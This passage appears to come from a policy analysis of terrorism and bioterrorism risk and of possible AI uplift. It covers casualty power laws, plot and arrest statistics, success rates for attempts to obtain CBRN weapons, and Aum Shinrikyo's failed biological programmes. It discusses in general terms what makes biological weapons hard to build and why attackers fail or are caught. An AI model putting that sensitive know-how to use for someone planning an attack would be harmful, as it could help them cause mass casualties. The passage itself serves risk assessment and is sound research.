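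This doesn't establish where the ceiling is, because Dickson and colleagues assumed one and took the sizes of gatherings from other research. They also acknowledge that the worst shootings may need separate treatment. When they let some attackers in the model seek out the largest gathering, they estimated that about 3% did, and the model fit the data slightly worse. Attackers this rare can have almost no effect on the fit and still cause the worst event.

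A lone gunman killed 69 people on the Norwegian island of Utøya in 2011, so any ceiling on deaths in a single-shooter attack is at least that high. *The Las Vegas Shootings* (Shultz, Thoresen and Galea, 2017) ranks Utøya as the only such attack deadlier than Las Vegas. Ceilings of 100 and 300 deaths would leave much the same record so far, but a ceiling of 100 would make Duwe's estimate of a 9% to 13% chance of 100 deaths far too high.

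### Richardson's law and the average war

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British pioneer of weather forecasting, studied "deadly quarrels" of every size, from homicides to world wars. Using data on wars from 1820 to 1945, he argued that their severity followed a power law and that new wars began at random, at a constant average rate.

*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) tested whether the severity of wars follows a power law and whether wars begin at a constant rate, using 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. Battle deaths ranged from 1,000, the minimum for inclusion, to 16.6 million in the Second World War. A power law fitted the 51 wars with at least 7,061 deaths, with an exponent of 1.53 ± 0.07 and a goodness-of-fit p-value of 0.78. The timing was also consistent with Richardson's constant rate, averaging one new war every 1.91 years. *Fat tailed distributions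 for deaths in conflicts and disasters* (2016) reports similar exponents of 1.54 to 1.64 from three databases that also cover other kinds of conflict.

With an exponent this low, the fitted curve has no finite average, but the average toll of real wars must be finite because a war cannot kill more people than are alive. Cirillo and Taleb (2015) addressed this problem in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*. They collected 565 conflicts from the past 2,000 years, each with more than 3,000 deaths among soldiers and civilians, and scaled the tolls to today's population. They then applied a transformation that barely changes ordinary tolls but stretches those near the world's population towards infinity. This let them fit an unbounded heavy-tailed curve, convert it back and calculate a finite average, which they call the shadow mean.

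For conflicts with at least 145,000 deaths on the rescaled measure, the shadow mean was 37 million deaths, about twice the observed average of 18 million. The ratio ranged from 1.85 to 2.88 depending on the threshold. Taleb's later book, *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), gives a ratio of three or more.

The argument that a short record underestimates a heavy-tailed average is sound. The size of the underestimate is much less certain, because it depends on the fitted curve holding for wars far worse than any in history. Under that curve, more than half of the shadow mean comes from conflicts that would kill more than 19% of the world's population, and no conflict in the data killed that large a share. Cirillo and Taleb showed that their exponent barely changes when they remove conflicts at random or vary the historians' estimates. Those checks address errors in the record, but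 they can't test whether the curve holds for wars deadlier than any recorded.

### The dispute over the long peace

Historians call the period since 1945 the long peace because it has had few very large wars. Steven Pinker and others see it as part of a real decline in violence, but Cirillo and Taleb replied that it is too short to show a decline. In their unscaled data, conflicts with at least 5 million deaths began 93 years apart on average, with wide variation, so several decades without one are weak evidence of change.

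Of the 95 wars, the deadliest quarter each had at least 26,625 battle deaths. Nineteen of these large wars began from 1823 to 1939, and only five from 1940 to 2003. Clauset tested whether luck could explain the drop by simulating histories that kept the years in which the wars began but drew each war's size at random from the historical sizes. In 62% of the simulated histories, some 64-year period was at least as peaceful as 1940 to 2003. Clauset estimated that the post-war pattern would have to last about another 100 years before it could be statistically distinguished from luck.

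As *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (2019) recounts, Spagat and Pinker objected that concluding there had been no change required directly comparing the years before and after the Second World War. Spagat and van Weezel made that comparison and found a significant decline for some definitions of a large war. Hjort estimated that the most likely date of a change in war sizes was 1965.

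The objection is reasonable, because a quiet period somewhere in 181 years is much more likely than one after a particular date. If large wars had occurred at a constant rate, the chance that five or fewer of the 24 would fall after 1939 is about 10%. That is some evidence of a decline, but the 1939 dividing line was chosen after looking at the data. Studies also disagree about when any change occurred. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) lists candidate dates from the 1830s to 1994, although several studies favour a date around 1950. Its own analysis found no decline in war sizes unless the data were transformed.

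Part of the dispute is whether to measure war deaths as a total or as a share of world population. Dividing by population makes older wars look larger and so tends to produce a decline. Clauset objects that this assumes violence grows in proportion to population, so that population growth in Canada would make a war in Yemen deadlier. But a per-person rate is the right measure of an individual's risk of dying in a war, and that risk can fall while the number of deaths stays the same. Clauset accepts that the causes of war may have changed since 1945 and argues only that any change in the overall pattern can't have been dramatic.

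### Comparing the exponents

| Events | Threshold for the fit | Exponent (± standard error) | Deadliest event | A tenfold larger toll is rarer by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US mass public shootings, 1976–2020 | 20 deaths | 3.4 ± 0.9 (eight events) | 60 | 250 |
| US school shootings, 1900–2023 (Lewis) | none | 2.58 (no error given) | 33, including the attacker | 38 |
| Terrorist attacks, 1968–2007 | 10 deaths | 2.4 ± 0.1 | 2,749 | 25 |
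| Armed conflicts, years 1–2015 (Cirillo and Taleb) | 25,000 deaths | 1.67 ± 0.05 | 73 million | 4.6 |
| Interstate wars, 1823–2003 (Clauset) | 7,061 battle deaths | 1.53 ± 0.07 | 16.6 million | 3.4 |

Wars clearly have a heavier tail than terrorist attacks in these fits, since the gap between their exponents, 1.53 and 2.4, is about seven times its standard error. We can't conclude that mass shootings have a lighter tail than terrorism, because the estimate from eight shootings is too uncertain.

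Most of the difference between wars and terrorism disappears when researchers count the battles and bombings within a war separately, as they do terrorist attacks. *Fundamental patterns and predictions of event size distributions in modern wars* finds that the exponents for events within nine modern wars cluster around 2.5, close to terrorism's. This suggests that the difference isn't mainly due to states' ability to kill on a scale that terrorist groups can't. Adding up a fixed number of independent events with that exponent would leave the exponent of the total unchanged, so the heavier tail of whole wars must come largely from how much wars differ in length, scale and escalation. Length alone doesn't explain it, because civil wars can last far longer than wars between states, yet are less severe, as *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025) notes.

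Organisation and weapons may affect how far the tail extends more than they affect its slope. The two deadliest lone gunmen killed 60 and 69 people. The organised force that attacked the Nova festival in 2023 killed more than 360, and the 9/11 hijackers, who also had a far more destructive weapon, killed thousands. This interpretation rests on a few extreme cases, and none of the fits estimates where a tail ends. Larger organisations also usually have deadlier weapons, so the record can't separate their effects.

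A single curve can also combine several processes. In the simulation by Dickson and colleagues, a mixture of two groups of attackers with thin-tailed tolls fitted better than a single group. In Colombia's civil war, *Explaining conflict violence in terms of conflict actor dynamics* found exponents that varied around 2.5 depending on which armed groups were fighting. Clauset suggests that the worldwide pattern of wars may have stayed steady by coincidence, because more conflict elsewhere offset a more peaceful Europe.

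Some researchers favour a single explanation. *Patterns in conflict dynamics in Yemen and Syria* describes a model, first published in 2005, in which armed groups continually merge and break up. The model predicts an exponent near 2.5 for events within any conflict, and later data have matched this prediction. A successful prediction is better evidence for the model than a curve fitted afterwards, but similar exponents can have different causes. For example, deaths in earthquakes have an exponent of 1.51, almost the same as deaths in wars.

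If the pooled curve combines different kinds of attacker, it can forecast the worst attacks only while the mix of attackers and their capabilities stay roughly the same. Past attacks by lone gunmen provide little evidence of what a lone attacker could do with a weapon that only organisations have had so far.

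## How many people try: plots, arrests and attempts to obtain unconventional weapons

Gill pointed out that the severity databases leave out plots that attackers abandoned or the authorities stopped. Without a count of those plots, nobody can say how often attempts succeed, or how many people an AI system might help to succeed.

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a study for the research organisation GovAI, started with the widest group, people whose beliefs could justify violence. Polls suggest that about 185,000 Americans think suicide bombing in defence of Islam can be justified, and that about 450,000 people in the most right-wing tenth of the population think the same of political murder. Very few of them act. At least 29 Americans a year joined jihadist groups, about one for every 6,000 jihadist sympathisers. There were about 20 far-right attacks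 and plots a year, or one for every 22,000 far-right sympathisers. Killings were rarer, with about one a year for every 115,000 jihadist sympathisers and one for every 650,000 far-right sympathisers.

### Arrests and plots in Europe

Europol's *EU TE-SAT 2026* (2026), the annual terrorism report of the European Union's police agency, lists 45 attacks in 2025, of which 22 were completed, 20 foiled and 3 failed. The completed attacks killed six people. In 2024 there were 58 attacks, of which 34 were completed, and five people died.

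Police arrested 486 people for terrorist offences in 2025, up from 449 the year before. About a fifth of these arrests (96) were for committing or preparing an attack. Most of the others were for offences such as propaganda, membership of a terrorist organisation, financing and threats. Some arrests concerned older attacks. Police arrested seven people for committing separatist attacks, although no country reported a verified separatist attack that year. The figures exclude ongoing investigations, which Europol describes as more numerous. Even a full count of investigations would not give the number of attackers, because police open many of them to find out whether a plot exists.

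Although 22 of 45 attacks were completed, this does not show that half of all attempts succeed, because countries probably differ in what they count as a foiled attack. France reported 3 completed attacks and 11 foiled ones, while Germany reported 4 completed attacks and none foiled, even though German police arrested a man that April on suspicion of preparing a serious act of violence. The rate also varies by ideology, with 9 of 24 jihadist attacks completed, compared with 11 of 12 by left-wing and anarchist attackers.

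### American plots and averted mass shootings

START's *Terrorism and Targeted Violence (T2V) in the United States* covers 2,976 successful, failed and foiled attacks from 2023 to 2025. Besides terrorism, it includes premeditated hate crimes, violence at schools and workplaces, and public mass violence by people with personal grievances. According to HSToday's *Report Tracks Nearly 3,000 Terrorism and Targeted Violence Incidents Across U.S*, 781 of these attacks (26%) caused casualties, killing 491 victims and injuring 1,231.

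Terrorism is a small part of that total. START's *August News* counts 235 terrorist plots in 2024 and 332 in 2025, while deaths rose from 10 to 42. *The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US* (2026), from ISD, a research organisation that studies extremism, lists 74 attacks and disrupted plots for 2025, less than a quarter of START's figure. For 2024, ISD's *Online Radicalization and the Nexus to Violence in the US* lists 58, of which 23 were successful attacks. ISD says its data are not exhaustive because they rely on public sources, and the two organisations also use different definitions.

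Most data on mass shootings leave out the averted ones. Fox's list requires at least four deaths, so it excludes people who are arrested the day before an attack and people who open fire but kill nobody. START's *Terrorism and Targeted Violence (T2V) in the United States Data Codebook* defines public mass violence more broadly, as an attack that caused, or was meant to cause, at least four deaths or injuries. This definition includes averted shootings, but researchers have to judge what an arrested person intended, often from a threat that may have been empty.

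This record may end because the Department of Homeland Security has told START that it intends to end the T2V project, which START calls the only public source of its kind.

### The share of attacks that kill

Many completed attacks kill nobody. Righetti, using the Global Terrorism Database, reports that about 25% of terrorist attacks in Europe (5,500 of 21,500) and about 11% in the United States (roughly 300 of 3,000) caused deaths. The worldwide share was 39% for 1970 to 2007.

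These shares are success rates only if every attacker meant to kill. In the EU in 2025, left-wing and anarchist attackers carried out 11 of the 22 completed attacks. They mainly targeted buildings and vehicles, and hurt nobody. The 22 attacks killed six people, so at most six attacks were deadly. That would be 27% of all completed attacks, but 55% of the 11 by other attackers.

### Attempts to obtain unconventional weapons

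Failed attempts are better documented for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. START's Violent Non-State Actor CBRN database includes plots that were abandoned or stopped by police. It covers individuals and groups acting independently of any state, usually for ideological reasons. Righetti used it to calculate how often people who tried to get such a weapon succeeded.

| Who tried | Attempts | Successful | Success rate |
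|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the database | 581 | 263 | 45% |
| Individuals | 82 | 21 | 26% |
| Anyone seeking a biological agent | 130 | 26 | 20% |
| Individuals seeking a biological agent | 48 | 10 | 21% |

START's own description of the database, in Binder's *Foundational Datasets* (2025), covers a slightly larger version with 593 "events" between 1990 and 2024. Of these, 284 (48%) were attacks or attempted attacks, and the rest were plots that never got that far. Binder does not say how many plotters obtained a weapon. The 48% is close to Righetti's 45%, but the two figures measure different things. Police may arrest someone who has a weapon but has not used it, and someone else may attempt an attack with a substance that turns out to be harmless.

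The overall success rate mostly reflects events involving organisations. Formal groups were behind 64% of the events and individuals behind 14%. At least 122 of the 284 attacks took place during an active insurgency. The main surges came from the Aum Shinrikyo cult in Japan in the early 1990s, al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2007 and Islamic State from 2014 to 2017. Without the 82 individuals, the success rate in Righetti's figures is 48%, almost twice the rate for individuals.

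The 21% success rate for individuals seeking biological agents comes from only 48 cases, so the 95% range from chance alone is roughly 12% to 34%. The rate is also weak evidence about how often someone would succeed with a contagious disease. Righetti notes that only 13 of the 48 cases involved something other than a toxin, a poison made by a living thing, and toxins can't spread from person to person.

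Few of these plots killed anyone. Binder reports that the weapon is known to have killed people in 65 of the 284 attacks. That is 23%, although the report gives 31.3%, which doesn't match its own counts. In another 28 attacks, the number of deaths is unknown. The known total over 35 years is 546 deaths, or about eight for each deadly attack.

The database leaves out purely criminal attacks, which include the deadliest ones by individuals. In a companion database of people rather than events, which goes back to 1932, Binder found 12 individuals who had each killed at least five people with such weapons. Together they killed 203 people. All 12 had criminal rather than ideological motives, and only one was known to have an advanced education.

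An older count gives a much higher success rate. Righetti cites a 2001 survey by Carus, which found 14 cases in the twentieth century of terrorists interested in biological weapons. Eight of them, or 57%, acquired one. The 95% range for that figure is about 33% to 79%, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap between it and the 20% in START's data. More likely, the two lists include different kinds of cases. A terrorist who acquired a weapon is much more likely to appear in a history of the subject than one who lost interest. Righetti treats the 57% as an overestimate for similar reasons.

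### Failures that nobody records

START compiles the CBRN database entirely from public sources, so the database covers attacks and trials much better than plans that someone works on for a month and then drops.

Several oddities in the data suggest that recording varies a great deal:

- China has 24 events in 35 years, and 22 of them come from a single year, 1998, when the government reported a series of events by one group.
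- The United States has 21% of all events and 35% of the people in the companion database. Binder thinks the main reason for the second figure is that American courts are more open than most.
- All 22 events linked to anti-abortion extremists were attacks, while only 2 of the 22 linked to the right wing were.

Some anti-abortion extremists probably abandoned their plans or were caught before carrying them out, without those failures becoming public.

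Even plots known to the authorities can go uncounted. Righetti quotes a US government report saying that state and local authorities have no duty to report ideologically motivated crimes they have dealt with themselves. Plotters also change weapons. Of 32 abandoned CBRN plots known to Binder, 12 led to a plot with conventional weapons. In Sydney in 2017, an Islamic State cell dropped a plan for a chemical attack, failed to get a bomb onto an aircraft and returned to the chemical plan before the police intervened. Binder suspects that many people who carried out conventional attacks had first considered a CBRN one, which would mean that some abandoned CBRN plans are recorded only as successful bombings or shootings.

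The poison ricin shows how large the undercount could be. Righetti found about eight public incidents in the United States this century, or roughly one every three years. Some experts Righetti interviewed felt strongly that the true number was above ten a year, more than thirty times as many. Their estimate isn't backed by published data, and it may include people who showed intent but did little about it. Eight does look too low, though, because START's separate prototype database of purely criminal events, which mainly covers 2014 to 2023, contains about 20 ricin cases. Of all events in that database, 62% took place in the United States.

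Missing failures make a success rate look too high. The following figures assume that START recorded every success but only some of the failures.

| True failures for each recorded one | Success rate, everyone | Success rate, individuals seeking biological agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (nothing missing) | 45% | 21% |
| 2 | 29% | 12% |
| 10 | 8% | 3% |
| 30 | 3% | 0.9% |

If the undercount of failures were as large as the experts believe it is for ricin, individuals would have made about 1,150 attempts to obtain biological agents instead of 48. Ten would still have succeeded, so the true success rate would be about one in 115 rather than one in five.

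The number of unrecorded failed attempts doesn't affect estimates of past harm, because a higher attempt rate and a lower success rate cancel out, but it can greatly affect estimates of harm from AI uplift. Suppose AI raises every attempter's chance of success by ten percentage points. That means about 5 more successes with 48 attempts and about 115 more with 1,150. If AI instead doubles everyone's chance, it adds 10 successes in both cases. A forecast therefore depends on whether uplift adds to the baseline or multiplies it, and on how many failed attempts went unrecorded. The effect of unrecorded attempts is probably smaller than this example suggests, since many of those attempters will have been less determined and would have given up even with help.

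Successes can also go unrecorded, for example when a poisoning is mistaken for an illness. This would cause an error in the opposite direction, but Righetti expects missed failures to be the larger problem because successes are easier to see.

### Estimating the rarest intent

Very few attackers want to kill as many people as possible, and fewer still would try to do it by starting an epidemic. Righetti defines serious intent as at least a month of sustained effort, which distinguishes it from telling a pollster that a pandemic would be good, or even being willing to press a button that caused one. The record contains almost no clear cases, so Righetti compares several indirect methods.

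Reference classes are the most common of these. The forecaster takes a similar event with a known frequency and judges whether the event in question is rarer. For example, 13 people in START's data, acting as individuals, pursued biological agents other than toxins over about 30 years, and perhaps half had a university education. Among about 21 million science graduates, that is about one per 100 million people a year. Rose Hadshar reviewed past groups that sought CBRN weapons, judged which would have pursued an epidemic if biology had allowed it, and arrived at about one per 450 million. Righetti also looked at other kinds of rare violence, including plots against US presidents, mass shootings and pilots who deliberately crashed their aircraft.

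The second method starts from the number of people whose beliefs could justify an epidemic. Righetti compared the sizes of online communities devoted to misanthropic, apocalyptic and radical environmental ideas with those of mainstream movements for which polls exist, which suggested that about 450,000 Americans might hold such beliefs. Righetti then multiplied a range of such estimates by three uncertain fractions: the share of believers who hold an extreme version of the belief, the share of extremists who act violently in a year, and the share of violent extremists who would choose to cause an epidemic. The median result was 0.1 attempts a year in the United States, with a 90% range from 0.006 to 1.7. The average was much higher, at 0.46, because a few combinations of high assumptions account for most of it.

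The third method is to ask forecasters. A 2025 study surveyed 46 subject-matter experts and 22 superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions). They estimated what share of various groups would spend at least a month in 2026 trying to create a weapon that could start an epidemic, intending to kill more than 10,000 people.

| Basis of the estimate | People considered | Rate per million people a year |
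|---|---|---|
| Beliefs and the share who act on them | US adults | 0.0005 |
| Past CBRN groups, as judged by Hadshar | Science graduates | 0.002 |
| Plots against US presidents | US adults | 0.0025 |
| Recorded pursuit of biological agents | Science graduates | 0.01 |
| Public mass shootings | US adults | 0.015 |
| Forecasting survey | People without specialist training | 0.1 |
| Murder-suicides by pilots | Commercial pilots | 0.3 |
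| Forecasting survey | Biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience | 10 |

The figure for presidents differs from the one in Righetti's main text, which gives about 0.1 plots per million person-years, based on 32 plots per 400 million person-years. The appendix gives one plot per 400 million person-years. The arithmetic supports the appendix, because 32 plots in about 80 years among an average of 175 million adults is one per 440 million person-years. The main text's rate is therefore at least 30 times too high.

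The figures for shootings and pilots are upper limits rather than estimates, because Righetti thinks epidemic terrorism is at least ten times rarer than either. Even without them, the estimates for non-specialists range from 0.0005 to 0.1, a factor of 200.

Part of the spread comes from chance. Righetti's main estimate from past cases treats the record as equivalent to two attempts in 30 years. If attempts occur at random, two cases are compatible with a true average of anywhere from 0.24 to 7.2 attempts over the same period, a thirtyfold range even if every judgement behind the estimate is sound. The belief method has a wider range because it multiplies several guesses, each of which can be off by a factor of ten.

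The methods also count different people. Hadshar's cases come from public records and so omit anyone who gave up quietly. The belief method omits people with no ideology, so Righetti considers it a lower limit. The forecasters could include secret attempts, but there is no record to check their answers against, and people are bad at telling a one-in-a-million chance from a one-in-a-hundred-million chance. The forecasters' median answers imply three to four serious attempts a year among the roughly 150,000 such biologists and 20 million science graduates that Righetti considers. Two respondents gave a rate of one in 1,000, which would mean 150 attempts a year among the biologists alone. Righetti suspects that some respondents misread the question, and treats the survey as an upper limit.

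Choosing among these methods is largely a matter of judgement. For example, Righetti's appendix averages the case-based and belief-based estimates to get 0.001 per million, while the model in the main text uses 0.03 for science graduates. Past cases deserve the most weight because they actually happened, but they give only a rough lower bound.

All of them also reflect a world where such an attack is very difficult, and that difficulty may affect how many people intend to try. Righetti argues that someone who expects a year of work and a 1% chance of success is less likely to start than someone who expects three months and a 20% chance. If so, the past attempt rate would underestimate the rate in a world where AI made success more likely.

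Evidence suggests that people who already have the skills for a biological attack rarely attempt one. *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, notes that the United States produces nearly 10,000 doctorates a year in biology and related fields. Yet the deadliest biological attack in the country's modern history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University told Transformer that having the skills "doesn't necessarily translate to wanting to use a bioweapon". However, the main suspect in the 2001 attacks was an anthrax researcher, as one would expect if expertise makes an attempt more likely.

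Commercial pilots are a useful comparison because they need no extra skill or equipment to kill a planeload of people. Righetti counts six murder-suicide attempts between 1970 and 2024 among about 333,000 pilots, or one a year for every three million pilots. The true rate was probably somewhat higher, because there were fewer pilots in earlier decades. The rate is very low, but about 30 times the rate at which science graduates are known to have pursued biological agents. Pilots who do this usually want to die, and a crash takes minutes rather than months, so the comparison can't show how many people would start an epidemic if it were easy. But it suggests that past biological attempts were rare partly because they are difficult, as well as because few people are willing to kill strangers.

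## Aum Shinrikyo and why most attackers fail

Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect behind the surge in CBRN events in the early 1990s, is the best-documented example of how hard such an attack is. It had money, scientists and five years, yet its biological weapons apparently harmed nobody. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) reconstructs the sect's weapons programmes from interviews with members, some of them on death row.

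Aum began as a yoga school in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. Its founder, Shoko Asahara, predicted the end of the world. At first he said his followers could prevent it, later that only they would survive it, and in the end that they should bring it about. Danzig and colleagues estimate that the sect had about 1,300 members in 1987 and 4,000 at the end of 1989. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* puts its Japanese membership in 1995 at about 10,000. The leaders most involved in the weapons work included a physicist, a virologist, a chemist and a doctor.

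Righetti cites an estimate that Aum was worth between $0.5 billion and $2 billion and spent about $60 million of it on weapons of mass destruction, after adjusting for inflation. Two state biological weapons programmes had comparable costs, about $30 million for South Africa's and about $80 million for Iraq's.

Aum spent about $7 million on the parliamentary election of February 1990, and Asahara won 1,783 votes. He then ordered senior followers to obtain a deadly bacterial toxin. They produced roughly 450 tonnes of liquid and sprayed it from trucks near the parliament, an airport, two American naval bases and other targets. Nobody fell ill, and the authorities didn't notice. A second biological programme in 1992 and 1993 also failed.

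Aum's chemical weapons did work. On 20 March 1995, members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people (RAND-MIPT lists 12) and sending about 6,000 to hospital. That was a small toll for a sect that wanted to hasten the apocalypse. Al-Qaeda spent about $900,000 on the 9/11 plot, by an estimate that Righetti also cites. That was less than a sixtieth of what Aum spent, and the attack killed over 200 times as many people in New York alone.

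Danzig and colleagues concluded that Aum's chemical programme was capable of more than the Tokyo attack showed. The sect had made considerable amounts of sarin in the laboratory, although its factory never produced any. Tomomasa Nakagawa, a doctor who took part in the programme, believed mass production was only a few years away.

### Many chances to fail

Danzig and colleagues give five possible reasons why Aum's first biological programme failed, and think several or all of them may apply. Their evidence was limited because the prison allowed interviews of at most an hour, without recordings, and the head of the biological programme would not talk to them. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of their research, calls the failure "over determined". Even with a potent agent, Aum would probably have struggled to produce and spread it.

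A long procedure can fail even if each step usually works. Righetti considers a laboratory procedure with 14 difficult steps. If an expert has a 16% chance of failing each step, a standard engineering estimate for complex tasks, the whole procedure succeeds 9% of the time. If the chance is 3%, close to the rate of complications in surgery, it succeeds 65% of the time.

Removing one of the 14 steps would raise the 9% chance of success only to 10%, but modest help with every step can raise it a great deal. As Righetti notes, the calculation makes success look too rare because it treats the steps as independent. Someone who has completed ten steps is probably better than average at the eleventh.

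### Knowledge and practical skill

Aum's scientists were well educated but lacked some of the specific skills they needed. The head of the biological programme had studied veterinary medicine and virology but, according to Bleek, lacked practical experience with bacteria. Members tested their first product on mice and found no toxic effect, although some of the mice died, which Nakagawa thought left some doubt about the result. A more experienced team might have recognised that the product was useless, but Aum used it anyway.

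Danzig thought practical skill was one reason Aum did better with chemical weapons than with biological ones. *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), a news report about the launch of the study, quotes him as saying that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas trained people can make chemical agents by following a recipe. But Aum could not get its factory working with a recipe alone.

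States have had similar trouble. According to Righetti, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) attributes the failure of many biological weapons programmes in the 1980s and 1990s to a lack of tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and struggle to write down. Danzig and colleagues explain one of Aum's failures the same way. They say a skilled researcher needed six months of practice in a leading laboratory to learn the procedure involved.

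### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Many analysts still treat tacit knowledge as a strong defence. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists it among the major constraints on biological terrorism, along with laboratories, materials and competent organisation. CSIS expects terrorist groups to need considerable expertise, money and support to overcome these constraints.

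Jia, Bostock and Mak, scientists at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, disagree. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (October 2026), they argue that “tacit knowledge” covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision and in weeks without it, but needs weeks to months to learn to carry out a whole procedure and spot common faults. By their estimate, learning to adapt a procedure to local conditions takes months to years, and learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. They accept that expert judgement is a real barrier for novices, but argue that the simplest route to harm requires only the basic skills.

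As evidence that these skills are common, they cite the 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences that American institutions awarded in 2022 and the 7,500 students who enter an annual competition to engineer biological systems. These figures are good evidence that many people can learn laboratory work, but weaker evidence about someone working alone, because students usually have teachers and a functioning laboratory.

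The main disagreement among experts is whether basic skills are enough. Some of those Righetti interviewed thought that even a biologist with a doctorate would struggle to reproduce a known virus outside their own specialism, while others thought most novices could do it with online resources. A working group convened by the World Health Organization in 2015 concluded that undergraduates who worked with viruses could recreate a dangerous one. The virologist Angela Rasmussen, responding to a later claim that many scientists had such skills, wrote that she spent half her doctorate trying to get one such experiment to work. Righetti considers the task difficult but not insurmountable for non-experts.

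Two members of Aum reported that bacterial contamination had spoiled the sect's first product. Jia and colleagues list contamination among the common problems that a beginner can learn to spot within months, yet Aum had a trained virologist and still used the product. Perhaps such skills are harder to learn without an experienced teacher, or the members may have had enough skill and the sect made bad decisions.

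The historical cases are also getting old. Righetti notes that many arguments about tacit knowledge rely on examples from the 1980s and 1990s, and that laboratory work has become simpler since then. Virologists wrote questions they thought would be obscure to anyone without hands-on experience, and AI systems answered them well. Some supposedly tacit knowledge can therefore be put into words, but a correct answer doesn't show that a novice could act on it. In 2025, researchers tested this with novices in a real laboratory.

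### Organisation and judgement

Asahara's authority made it easy to start the weapons programmes and supply them with people and money. According to Danzig and colleagues, it also left important decisions to people badly placed to make them. He promoted followers for their devotion to the sect's ascetic training. He also had some who opposed him isolated or killed, which probably discouraged others from telling him that a weapon didn't work.

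The sect was also easily distracted. Bleek describes members visiting an archive in Serbia to study machines that were supposed to cause earthquakes, and buying land in Australia to prospect for uranium. Other members were fascinated by the idea of reflecting the sun's rays with mirrors in space several miles across.

Danzig and colleagues expect concentrated power to distort decisions in other terrorist groups too. Aum was an extreme case, but more conventional organisations have also hindered their own work. Soviet laboratories withheld information about anthrax weapons from one another, and Righetti thinks this was probably because they were competing.

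Lone attackers avoid these problems but make other mistakes. Kenyon, Baker-Beall and Binder reviewed 109 sources in *Lone-Actor Terrorism* and found that lone attackers vary widely. Righetti cites their review as evidence that many are incompetent and prone to practical errors. CSIS says many attacks fail because of stress, inexperience or poor logistics. Most terrorists use guns and bombs, so these failures mainly involve familiar weapons. Attacks with unfamiliar weapons are likely to go wrong more often.

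### Secrecy, leaks and time to arrest

Aum restricted its weapons work mainly to a small group of leaders. According to Bleek, about a dozen people in Asahara's inner circle carried out the crimes. Restricting the work helped keep the programmes secret, but Danzig and colleagues found that it also cut the sect off from skills it needed. They expect other groups to face the same dilemma.

Even weak policing slowed Aum down. In autumn 1990 police arrested three of its leaders for fraud in a land purchase. The arrests led the sect to expect a raid, so it dismantled its chemical and biological facilities and did not revive the biological programme until 1992. But the police missed a good opportunity in 1993. They collected samples after neighbours complained about a foul smell from one of Aum's buildings, but nobody tested the samples until after the Tokyo attack.

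Lone attackers have no accomplices to betray them, but many reveal their plans to someone. RUSI (2016), a British security think tank, studied these disclosures using a database of 120 lone attackers from across Europe. Estimates of how common they are depend heavily on what counts as a disclosure. Righetti cites one study in which 21% shared details of a planned attack, another in which 26% disclosed specific intentions, and a third in which 76% leaked information of some kind.

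*Lone Wolf Terrorists and Mass Murderers*, from the National Institute of Justice, compares 71 lone terrorists with 115 solo mass murderers. The terrorists were significantly more likely to tell friends, family or a wider audience that they intended to commit violence. Police may therefore have a better chance of preventing ideological attacks than mass shootings by people with personal grievances.

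Righetti uses the leakage figures to estimate that at most about 75% of lone attackers would keep an operation secret. This estimate counts every leak as a failure, but the person who hears about a plan may not believe it or report it. START reports that lone attackers were arrested an average of more than 1,900 days after their first preparatory act, compared with 370 days for members of groups. Half of the group members and 80% of the lone attackers remained free for over a year.

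These figures come from *Patterns of Lone Actor Terrorism in the United States* (Smith, Roberts and colleagues, 2015), which covers 264 completed or prevented attacks since 1980 and the 314 people charged over them. The average can be raised considerably by a few extreme cases, such as Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", who sent bombs for 17 years before his arrest. Lone attackers also took fewer preparatory steps for each attack than group members did, so they didn't necessarily work on attacks throughout their 1,900 days at large. The data come from federal prosecutions, so they leave out anyone the authorities never identified.

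START (2014) also found that lone attackers made up only 6% of terrorists in the United States but were responsible for 25% of the incidents. Much of that gap exists because a group attack involves at least two people. Still, accomplices clearly add risk as well as skills and labour, because each of them could talk, make a mistake or attract police attention.

### Giving up

Aum kept trying despite repeated accidents and failures. Danzig and colleagues see this persistence as a warning that a group may still succeed after early failures. Most people who start preparing an attack probably give up much sooner.

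Righetti estimated how many people who had already put in a month of effort would keep going. One source was a set of terrorist and criminal plots whose planning times Rose Hadshar had judged from public reports. Another was the 2025 survey of biosecurity experts and superforecasters.

| Still trying after | Past plots | Forecasting survey | Righetti's estimate (90% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 46–58% | about 35% | 32% (20–60%) |
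| 6 months | 37–64% | about 15% | 16% (7–40%) |
| 12 months | 5–45% | about 5% | 8% (2–30%) |
| 24 months | 5–25% | about 1% | 4% (1–20%) |

In Righetti's estimates, the number of people still trying halves each time the duration doubles. Past plots suggest more persistence, but they probably overstate it because so many abandoned plans go unrecorded. The forecasters expected less persistence, perhaps because they thought the difficulty of a biological weapon would discourage people. Righetti also compared the estimates with how long people keep to diets, New Year's resolutions and gym memberships, a sign of how little direct evidence exists.

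Righetti calculated from the survey's median answers that few science graduates would keep working for at least six months, but that those who did would account for about 85% of the group's successes. Righetti therefore argues that AI would have to speed up novices' work substantially within three to six months to raise their overall success rate much.

### Simple weapons and group size

Attackers also have good reasons to avoid difficult weapons. According to CSIS, guns and several types of bomb accounted for more than 80% of terrorist attacks in the past decade. These weapons are cheap and dependable, while a failed experiment can expose a network and waste scarce money. Most attackers don't need to kill as many people as possible, because a shooting or vehicle attack can spread fear and attract attention with only a few deaths.

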